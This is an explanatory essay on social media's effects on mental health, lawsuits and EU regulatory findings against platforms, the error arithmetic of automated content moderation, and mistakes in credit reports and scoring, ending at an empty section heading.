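In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin matched the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with a long-running survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. Subtracting one change from the other would remove any trend common to both groups, such as a general rise in anxiety among students.

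Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, an increase estimated at about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Further tests suggested that Facebook harmed students by leading them to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

The estimate could be misleading if colleges tended to get Facebook just before their students' mental health worsened for some other reason. Earlier trends showed no sign of this. Because Facebook reached a whole college at about the same time, the estimate also includes effects on students who did not join but whose friends did, which is an advantage over most experiments.

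The main difficulty is applying the result to today's feeds. Facebook introduced its News Feed only in September 2006, and in the period studied it had no autoplaying videos or smartphone app. Students mostly looked at one another's profiles. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm young adults, but it can't show whether recommender systems have made the harm worse, or whether 14-year-olds react the way college students did.

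### Experiments with quitting

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reported that those who deactivated it scored about 0.09 standard deviations better on an index of well-being.

A much larger experiment took place before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 users of Facebook or Instagram. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the others for only the first week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports that leaving Facebook improved people's scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved them by 0.041. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25. That would fit the worries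 about teenage girls, but the paper presents this result as exploratory, and comparing many subgroups can turn up differences by chance.

Participants in such experiments know that they have quit, so some may report feeling better because they expect to. The weeks before an election are also unusual, because leaving Facebook then may mostly mean escaping political arguments. The experiments could also underestimate harm, because a person who quits alone still has friends who use the apps and may miss invitations or jokes that everyone else has seen. Students would not miss out in this way if their whole school quit together.

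Some researchers do not accept that experiments have shown any harm. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who thinks the harm is large, and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that the pool mixed very short breaks from social media, when people may miss their phones, with longer ones that showed clearer benefits. Ferguson's average is slightly higher than Allcott's estimates from 2020. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the average effect is real and whether an effect that small matters, and less about its size.

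### Correlations among teenagers

Most studies of teenagers are correlational, meaning they compare those who use social media more with those who use it less. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Those who used digital technology more had slightly lower well-being, but the link was only a little stronger than the one for eating potatoes regularly. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

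Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that this analysis combined boys with girls, and social media with television and other technology. For girls and social media alone, Haidt estimates that the correlation between use and poor mental health is between 0.15 and 0.20. At 0.20, girls whose use is one standard deviation above average would score about 0.2 standard deviations worse than average on mental health. In his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s.

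The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, objected that such correlations don't show what causes what. She argued that studies following teenagers over time suggest that those who already have problems use social media more, or use it differently. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in a late 2023 report that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

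Haidt also argues, much as Rose did about soft water, that if social media changed how a whole generation spends its time, a girl who never opens Instagram would still find her friends at home on their phones. This could well be true, but then a weak correlation can't count against the theory. Only comparisons between whole groups, like the one in the college study, could test it. Australia has made another such comparison possible by barring under-16s from social media since December 2025. In *Just One More Video…* (Verfassungsblog, March 2026), Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt thought it far too soon to judge whether the ban was working.

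### From a small average to severe cases

As with political hostility, a small average effect can add many severe cases. Suppose a country has 10 million teenagers whose depression scores would follow a bell curve without social media, and the worst 10% of those scores count as severe. Suppose also that social media worsens every teenager's score by the same amount, equal to one of the estimates from young adults or adults.

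| Estimate | Worsening of each score | Share with severe depression | Extra severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social media | none | 10.0% | none |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | 0.041 SD | 10.7% | about 74,000 |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook (2020 election) | 0.060 SD | 11.1% | about 109,000 |
| Braghieri and colleagues, Facebook at colleges | 0.085 SD | 11.6% | about 157,000 |

A shift of 0.060 SD raises the number of severe cases by 11%, and the proportional increase is larger with a stricter threshold. If only the worst-off 1% before the shift counted as severe, the same shift would raise the number of severe cases by 17%, from 100,000 to about 117,000.

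The number of extra severe cases changes if some teenagers suffer much more than others. If a random 6% got worse by a full SD and the rest did not change, the average decline would still be 0.06 SD, but there would be about 173,000 extra severe cases instead of 109,000. Those teenagers would also be much more ill than they would otherwise have been. If only teenagers in very good mental health got worse, and only slightly, there might be no extra severe cases.

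Social media may also help some teenagers while harming others. An average of 0.06 SD could result from a large benefit for an isolated teenager who finds friends online and a larger harm for one who sees only dieting videos. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to report effects across the full range of scores, in samples large enough to include many severely depressed teenagers.

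### The US trials

The first individual case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old Californian, known in court as Kaley or KGM, who started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public reports that she told the court she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distorted view of one's appearance, while constantly comparing herself with others. US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked the apps' design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. They compared the apps to a "digital casino".

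Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, argued that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. They pointed to medical records describing emotional and physical abuse at home, and said that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of the total. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

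The jurors had to decide only whether the platforms were a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems, not whether the platforms had created them. Because it was a civil case, they needed only to find this more likely than not. The verdict rests on evidence about one woman's life, so it does not show how many other users suffer in the same way. It also does not single out the recommender system, because the jury considered the design as a whole. The case was a test for about 2,000 pending lawsuits, but later juries are free to disagree.

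A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and failing to protect young users from child predators. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), that jury also found that the platforms harm children's mental health. But the case rested on consumer protection law, which covers what companies tell the public, so the size of the award doesn't measure the effect of the feeds.

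In early June the judge in Los Angeles refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its appeal in July, and Google said it would also appeal. Meta maintained that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That is a reasonable argument about teenagers in general, but it is less persuasive about an individual, because an app can be one of several causes of a person's illness. ABC News reports that Meta also plans to appeal in New Mexico.

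The cases that followed ended in settlements. In August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). That is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* gives the amount as "up to" $17.1 billion. Under the proposed deal, Meta would also set a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during weekday school hours and limit features that encourage comparison, such as "like" counts.

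A second Los Angeles trial, with two plaintiffs, reached jury selection on 28 October. Meta settled two days later, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled on 2 November, according to its *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. That left Kaley's as the only individual case with a verdict. A settlement is poor evidence about causation, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial whether or not its product caused the harm. The design changes could be more informative if Meta applies the time cap in some states before others, because researchers could then compare teenagers across those states, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges.

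### The European Commission's preliminary findings

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess certain systemic (society-wide) risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Harm to users' mental well-being is one of those risks. A platform can therefore break the law by assessing a risk badly, even if the risk later turns out to be small. The European Commission does not need to prove that a feed made any particular person ill.

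On 6 February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had failed to assess how its design could harm users. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also judged that TikTok's time limits were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen breaks and change its recommender system. Lievens and colleagues report that TikTok called the Commission's description of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless".

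The Commission reached similar conclusions about Meta on 10 July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It found that teenagers could easily dismiss even the time limits that Instagram and Facebook turn on for them by default. It wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

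The third set of findings, published on 6 November, concerned rabbit holes. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* argued that endless repetition of videos about sadness, isolation or body image could damage users' mental health. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) reports that officials told journalists EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. That slightly overstates the novelty, given what the Commission had asked of Meta in July. The Commission acknowledged that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but said the company had not analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

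All three sets of findings were still preliminary in early November 2026. This means the Commission has investigated and formed a view, but the company can still read the file and respond. The Commission can impose a fine only if it makes a final decision against the company. The fine can be up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue. The company could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

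Such a challenge might succeed. Julian Morgan regards addictive design as a serious harm, but argues in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the law is too vague to support the Commission's demands. The Digital Services Act does not mention infinite scroll or autoplay, so a company can reasonably ask how it was supposed to know it had to switch them off. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design before bringing these cases, but did not.

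The objection is weaker for children than for adults. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under a different article of the same law. Lievens and colleagues note that under these guidelines, platforms should turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default and should not expose them to endless scrolling. From then on, TikTok and Meta knew what the Commission expected for minors, whatever a court decides about other users.

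A ruling is probably years away. When the Commission fined X under the same law, its final decision came about 17 months after its preliminary findings, according to Morgan. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in mid-2027, on Meta's at the end of that year, and on TikTok's rabbit holes in spring 2028, before any appeals. A child who was 13 when the Commission opened its case against Meta in May 2024 would be 16 or 17 by then.

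## Automated content moderation

TikTok supported a lower risk rating for its feed by citing the rule-breaking videos it had removed. Platforms and governments have generally seen automated moderation as a protection against other dangers. Facebook's critics in Myanmar complained that the company removed too little, too late. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) describes how governments pressed platforms to remove violent material faster, especially after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019.

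The AI Act's high-risk list does not mention moderation, and the European Commission has given spam filters, a simple form of moderation, as an example of minimal risk. That rating seems reasonable for any single decision, because removing a post by mistake usually does little harm. But the largest platforms remove millions of items a day, and some of their mistakes do much more harm.

### How a platform decides what to remove

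Moderation software first compares each upload with files the platform has already banned. It converts the upload into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and blocks it if the hash matches that of a banned file. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to pool their hashes of terrorist content, and by July 2020 the shared database held more than 300,000. According to Human Rights Watch, editing a video, for example by speeding it up, prevents a match. Pooling can also spread mistakes, because a small platform without the staff to check each match will probably block whatever is in the database.

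Matching finds only copies, so platforms use classifiers to find new material. These are machine-learning models that learn from posts people have labelled. A classifier scores how likely each post is to break a particular rule. If the score is above a threshold, the software can remove the post at once. Less certain cases go to human reviewers, whose decisions help train the next version of the classifier.

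Users can appeal when their content is removed. If they don't appeal, or if they lose, they may get a "strike" on their account. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the body that Meta set up to review its moderation, a first strike usually brings only a warning. Later strikes bring restrictions, and Meta closes the account if the user gets enough strikes within a year. For some violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, Meta can close an account after one offence.

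Large language models have begun to replace human reviewers. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that these models handled about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

### Thresholds and the arithmetic of errors

The table below describes an imaginary platform with 100 million new posts a day, of which 0.2%, or 200,000, are abusive. One classifier scores every post, and only the threshold for removal changes.

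| Threshold | Abusive posts removed | Abusive posts missed | Acceptable posts removed | Share of removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 36% |
| Middle | 150,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 12% |
| High | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |

At the low threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only one acceptable post in 1,000. More than a third of its removals are still mistakes, because acceptable posts outnumber abusive ones by about 500 to 1.

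Raising the threshold from low to middle spares 80,000 acceptable posts a day and lets through 30,000 more abusive ones. Raising it again, from middle to high, spares only 18,000 more acceptable posts and lets through another 50,000 abusive ones. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on what the posts contain. A missed death threat does more damage than a missed insult, so a platform may reasonably use different thresholds for different rules. A better classifier would reduce both kinds of error. Human review of every post that scores between the low and high thresholds would too, but reviewers on this platform would have to read about 178,000 posts a day.

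In January 2025, Meta announced that it would loosen enforcement because its systems were making too many mistakes. According to the estimate behind that decision, repeated in Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items every day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes actions against large spam attacks. At two million removals a day, the minimum implied by "millions", this rate would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day, or 73 to 146 million a year.

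Meta later began to publish counts of wrongful removals. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported over 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Together that is about 570,000 a day. But users produced hundreds of billions of items in those three months, so at most about one item in 3,800 was wrongly removed. At that rate, if mistakes were spread evenly, someone who posted twice a day would wrongly lose a post about once every five years.

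An overall error rate can hide much worse results for particular rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges that the overall figure mostly reflects the areas where the company removes the most content, mainly spam. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam but only 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct and 5.1 million of bullying, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If 92% of the spam removals were correct but only half of the hateful conduct and bullying removals were, the combined accuracy would still be 91%.

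### YouTube's choice in 2020

In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic left YouTube with far fewer human reviewers, so it let software remove many videos without review, knowing that some of them broke no rule. Removing only what the remaining staff had time to check would have left more harmful videos online. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company made this choice "because responsibility is our top priority". For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

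YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of 2020, up from 6.1 million in the first. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and the number of videos YouTube restored roughly quadrupled to 161,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. About half of appeals succeeded, up from about a quarter in the first quarter of the year.

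These figures leave the true number of mistakes very uncertain. The restored videos were only 1.4% of all removals, but fewer than 3% of removals were appealed. If the removals that were not appealed had been wrong as often as those that were, there would have been about 5.7 million mistakes. The real number was probably well below that, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, but probably well above 161,000, since many people never bother to appeal.

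YouTube limited the damage by not issuing strikes for videos that software had removed without human review, unless the company was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals.

### Arabic and Hebrew

In May 2021, during two weeks of fighting between Israel and Hamas, civil society groups complained to Meta about its restrictions on Palestinians' posts and about antisemitic posts and incitement. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to investigate. In its 2022 review, BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed some content and missed other content that broke its rules, in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, and had missed more Hebrew content that broke its rules.

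BSR attributed the difference partly to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which led it to search Arabic posts for violations much more actively. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators just before the crisis. Its rules on dangerous organisations also contributed, because they incorporate legal duties about designated terrorist groups. BSR said the wrongful removals may have happened because the Arabic classifiers made more errors with the Palestinian dialect and because Meta sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand it. It suggested that Meta investigate both possibilities.

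Users whose posts Meta had wrongly removed also collected false strikes, which made their later posts harder to find. The strikes stayed in place for anyone who had not appealed. BSR considered this especially serious for journalists and activists, who needed to reach people during the fighting.

BSR published no error rates. It had seen internal data but judged them unfit for detailed publication, and nobody knew how much content from Israel and Palestine actually broke the rules. Its review is therefore stronger evidence that Arabic and Hebrew content was treated unequally than of how large the difference was. People, rather than software, made some of the mistakes. A contractor's employee, working from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results.

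In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it was already following before the review. Since November 2024, it has sent Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to know the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gave no before-and-after figures. Citing limited resources, it dropped a proposal to track how often hateful content targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Without such tracking, it's hard to tell whether Meta protects some groups less well than others.

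### Lost evidence of war crimes

A video of an execution may look the same whether the killers uploaded it to celebrate or a witness uploaded it to document the crime. Classifiers often can't distinguish the two, and hash matching isn't designed to, because it identifies the file regardless of why someone posted it.

In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 social media items that it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 619 of them, or 11%, were gone. The Economist reported that 21% of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos catalogued by the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence from Syria's civil war, were no longer available, or about 370,000 videos (quoted on the Nexa mailing list, 2020). The group estimates losses with a script that checks each month whether the original posts are still online, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

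Videos that YouTube has restored are better evidence of moderation errors than missing videos, since people also delete their own posts or close their accounts. TRT World reports that the Syrian Archive has helped restore more than 650,000 videos removed since 2017. Platforms also remove human rights evidence deliberately. YouTube deleted the accounts of three Palestinian human rights groups, and with them over 700 videos. *YouTube Quietly Erased More Than 700 Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations* (Mazurov and Valdez, 2025) attributes the deletions to US sanctions.

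In 2023 BBC journalists tested moderation by uploading four videos of civilians killed near Kyiv from new dummy accounts. Instagram removed three within a minute, and YouTube removed them within ten minutes, according to The New Arab's *Tech companies' use of AI risks erasing evidence of potential war crimes*. The test was tiny, and an established news organisation might have fared better than an account with no history, though witnesses to a massacre may well have new accounts too.

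Deleting a violent video barely affects most users, but a victim may need it in court years later. Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten cases in which prosecutors in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden had won convictions of people linked to war crimes, at a time when courts were relying increasingly on social media content. If software blocks a video before anyone sees it, investigators may never learn that it existed. Human Rights Watch therefore proposed that platforms give removed material to an independent archive. This would greatly reduce the harm from mistaken removals without requiring platforms to show violent videos to the public.

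### Wrongful account bans

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts, many of them for supposed child sexual exploitation. More than 500 wrote to the BBC. One was a former teacher. Instagram banned his account in May, restored it with an apology in late July, and banned it again hours after the BBC asked about his case. In the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, he describes his fear that the police would come to his door. The BBC understands that a human moderator had reviewed and upheld the first ban.

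Meta admitted to a problem with Facebook Groups but denied that there was a wider one. It had strong reasons to act quickly against child abuse, and in July 2025 it announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. That month it also changed its rules to let it disable accounts for liking or saving such material (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*).

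Complaints continued in 2026. A couple in Portugal lost accounts with nearly a million followers that they used to run an English-teaching business, and Meta rejected their appeal a week later. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking for explanations and human review. Another user, who organises Juneteenth celebrations in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. In such a case, the software may identify the content correctly but penalise the account's owner instead of the hackers.

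Nobody outside Meta can say how common wrongful bans are. Some of the people who complain may have broken the rules, and 60,000 is a tiny share of Meta's users. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments in its first case about an account ban, many from people with similar stories, but it cannot hear their appeals.

Meta defends its new AI tools by saying that they make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. It also said that older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. If the 13% figure is right, automating the first decision could help innocent users, but automating the appeal as well is riskier. If a first check bans 1,000 innocent people and a second check has a 10% chance of upholding each ban, about 100 people stay banned, provided the two checks' errors are unrelated. But if the same model makes both decisions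 and misreads each photo the same way both times, all 1,000 could stay banned.

Even a brief suspension can do harm at the wrong moment. On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action to encourage early voting. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of activity, then said its security software had mistaken an AI tool's rapid reading of profiles for an attack. A count of errors would include this suspension as a single error, the same as suspending an account with ten followers.

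### The case for automation

The main argument for automation is volume. TikTok removed 80 million videos in three months, 94.2% of them before anyone had watched them, according to BBC's *Are tech companies removing evidence of war crimes?*. Reviewing those videos for one minute each would take almost 2,800 people working full time over the same three months, and they would first have to find the videos among a far larger number of harmless ones. Speed matters too, because a livestreamed murder spreads within minutes.

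Moderating content can harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said that viewing violent and abusive material had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Hash matching can block a known video of child abuse without anyone watching it again.

Too little automation can also be unfair. BSR's review found that the lack of a Hebrew classifier was a main reason Meta left up more Hebrew incitement. Missed abuse can be severe. In the Oversight Board's case, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

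### Meta's loosening of enforcement in 2025

In January 2025, Meta limited its proactive searches mainly to illegal content and severe violations, and relied more on users' reports for the rest. It also switched off some error-prone systems and required more confidence before removing a post. Meta reported that its moderation mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a total reduction of more than 75%.

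Much of this decline could have come from Meta removing less content. Removals for hateful conduct were 54% lower than in the first quarter of 2024, and removals for bullying were 35% lower. Meta had also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, so some posts it would once have removed no longer broke any rule. Social Media Today objected that Meta's systems could have caught much of this content and that the company was presenting its decision to let more through as a success.

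The worldwide error rate supports some of that criticism. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts accuracy at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was still a mistake. That is only slightly better than the lower end of Meta's estimated error rate for December 2024, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of content.

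Meta measures missed abuse by estimating prevalence, the share of content views that are of posts that break a rule. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose only slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose much more.

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
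| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New reviewer training and labelling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta gave no figure for the second quarter of 2025 in its summary, but said that prevalence had risen because of its efforts to reduce mistakes. One would expect this trade-off from a higher threshold. It is unclear how much of the threefold rise came from the loosening, because Meta changed how it labelled samples in the third quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the next figures would rely partly on AI to measure prevalence, which makes the last row harder to compare with the others.

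All of these numbers come from Meta, and the early ones on mistakes cover only the United States. A researcher could not use them to work out how many abusive posts Meta let through for each mistake it avoided.

### What the EU's database can reveal

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account. All but the smallest platforms must also send a copy to a public database that the European Commission has run since 2023. Each entry records the kind of restriction, the grounds for it, whether software detected the content, and whether software made the decision.

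Researchers can use these entries to see how much each platform relies on automation and when its behaviour changes. For example, a sudden jump in Instagram suspensions for child exploitation in spring 2025 would support users' complaints of a wave of bans, although it could also mean that Meta was catching more offenders.

The database cannot show which of those decisions were wrong. Entries leave out the post itself, to protect personal data, and do not record whether the user later won an appeal. Platforms fill in the entries themselves and may differ on what counts as an automated decision. Posts that a platform wrongly left up don't appear. The database is also of little use for studying the moderation of posts from Gaza or Syria, because the law protects users in the EU. The Act also requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official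 EU language, but these languages do not include Arabic or Hebrew.

To measure mistakes independently, researchers would need a random sample of removed posts, including their content, and reviewers who know the language. They would also need a sample of posts still online to estimate how much abuse the platform had missed. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, so they could ask for both samples.

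## Credit scoring

Outsiders have measured errors in credit reports more directly than errors in content moderation. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, published a study of 1,001 people who had reviewed their credit reports with a trained helper. One in five had an error that a credit bureau then corrected.

Credit scoring also differs from the earlier cases because lawmakers paid attention to it. The United States has regulated credit reports since 1970, and the EU has put creditworthiness assessment on the AI Act's high-risk list. But the early laws left it mainly to individuals to find and dispute mistakes, and lenders came to see scores as a neutral improvement on the judgement of loan officers, which was true in some respects.

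### How lenders turn a record into a score

Lenders tell credit bureaus how much each customer has borrowed and whether the customer repays on time. The bureaus compile this into a file on each person. To build a score, statisticians take many old files, note which borrowers later stopped paying, and fit a model that estimates the odds of repayment from a file. They then convert the model into points. The scorecard below is an invented example.

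| Information in the file | Anna | Points | Ben | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | None | 230 | None | 230 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 20% | 170 | 20% | 170 |
| Age of oldest account | 12 years | 150 | 1 year | 90 |
| Types of account | Card and car loan | 90 | Card | 70 |
| Recent applications for credit | One | 60 | One | 60 |
| **Score** | | **700** | | **620** |

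On this scale, every 40 points double the odds that a borrower will repay:

score = 660 + 40 × log₂(odds of repayment ÷ 50)

The odds of repayment are 100 to 1 for Anna and 25 to 1 for Ben, so about 1% of people with Anna's score will default and about 4% of people with Ben's. A lender can set a cut-off, say 640, and refuse Ben, or it can lend to both and charge Ben more.

Ben has never missed a payment, but he loses 80 points because people who, like him, have a short credit record and only one kind of account have defaulted more often. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union described this method as assuming that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics. If the lender refuses Ben, it never learns whether he would have repaid, so its accounts show bad loans but not the good customers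 it turned away.

### From loan officers to scores

The American company Fair, Isaac, now called FICO, began selling scorecards in the 1950s and introduced a general-purpose score for US lenders in 1989. A score was faster and cheaper than a loan officer's judgement, and more consistent, because identical files got identical scores. Race was not an input. Lenders and regulators also had reason to distrust loan officers. In 1996, Munnell and colleagues found evidence that lenders in Boston discriminated when deciding which applicants to accept.

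Congress had passed two laws on credit before scoring became widespread. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to dispute what is in their files and requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race two years later. US fair-lending law also restricts practices that disadvantage a minority for reasons unrelated to creditworthiness.

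Lawmakers recognised that credit decisions could harm people, including whole groups. But a credit file can be wrong, or contain too little information, without anyone discriminating. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 dealt with such problems one file at a time and did not require anyone to measure their total harm to the population. Congress did not order the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports until 2003.

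### Errors in the files

Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, described the resulting study to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. The participants and their helpers reviewed 2,968 reports from the three national bureaus, looking for errors that could affect a person's credit standing. The results were as follows:

| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a possible error | 262 | 26% |
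| A bureau changed at least one report | 206 | 21% |
| Credit score changed as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier, so credit would probably cost less | about 50 | 5% |

According to the FTC, about one person in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100. On the invented scale above, a person who wrongly lost 25 points would seem about one and a half times as likely to default. The same error would put someone with a true score of 660 below the cut-off of 640.

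If 200 million Americans have credit files, 5% of them is 10 million people. With a sample of this size, that estimate could be off by about 3 million in either direction through chance alone. The estimate for the largest errors is much less certain, because one in 250 is only about four participants.

The researchers counted an error as confirmed if a bureau changed the report. This may have inflated the figures, because bureaus must also delete items that they can't verify, some of which will be true. But bureaus may also reject valid complaints, which would lower them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), another US regulator, found in its *Consent Order* (2025) that Equifax, one of the three national bureaus, handled about 765,000 disputes a month. In the vast majority, Equifax accepted the data supplier's answer without any review.

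In a press release titled *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* (PR Newswire), the credit-reporting industry argued that few errors affect people's creditworthiness, and cited a CFPB finding that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers file a dispute. The argument about creditworthiness has some force, since half of the participants in the FTC study who disputed something saw no change in their score. But the low dispute rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because people can't dispute errors they haven't seen. When the FTC helped people check their reports, 26% found something to dispute.

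### The Equifax fault of 2022

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores, and some calculations began to use a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date was in the past, for example, a late payment would have looked more recent than it was. The fault lasted until 8 April. The CFPB later concluded that Equifax had put test code into the live system.

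Equifax's own analysis showed that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB said that thousands may have been offered worse credit terms. That number is much smaller because ten points matter only to someone close to a lender's cut-off or to the boundary between two prices. None of these people could have prevented the error, and few would have had reason to suspect it. One faulty line of code lowered hundreds of thousands of scores at once, far more than a loan officer would affect by misreading a date on one application.

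Equifax agreed to the CFPB's order in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. In PYMNTS' *Equifax to Settle CFPB Allegations of Inaccurate Credit Reports*, the company said it had publicly disclosed the investigation in 2022. The $15 million penalty doesn't measure the harm from the fault, because it also covers other failings. For instance, the CFPB found that Equifax had reported information from identity theft that it should have blocked. In a separate settlement with New York over the scores of about 77,000 residents, Equifax agreed to pay $725,000, or about $9 per resident, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

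### Thin files and better models

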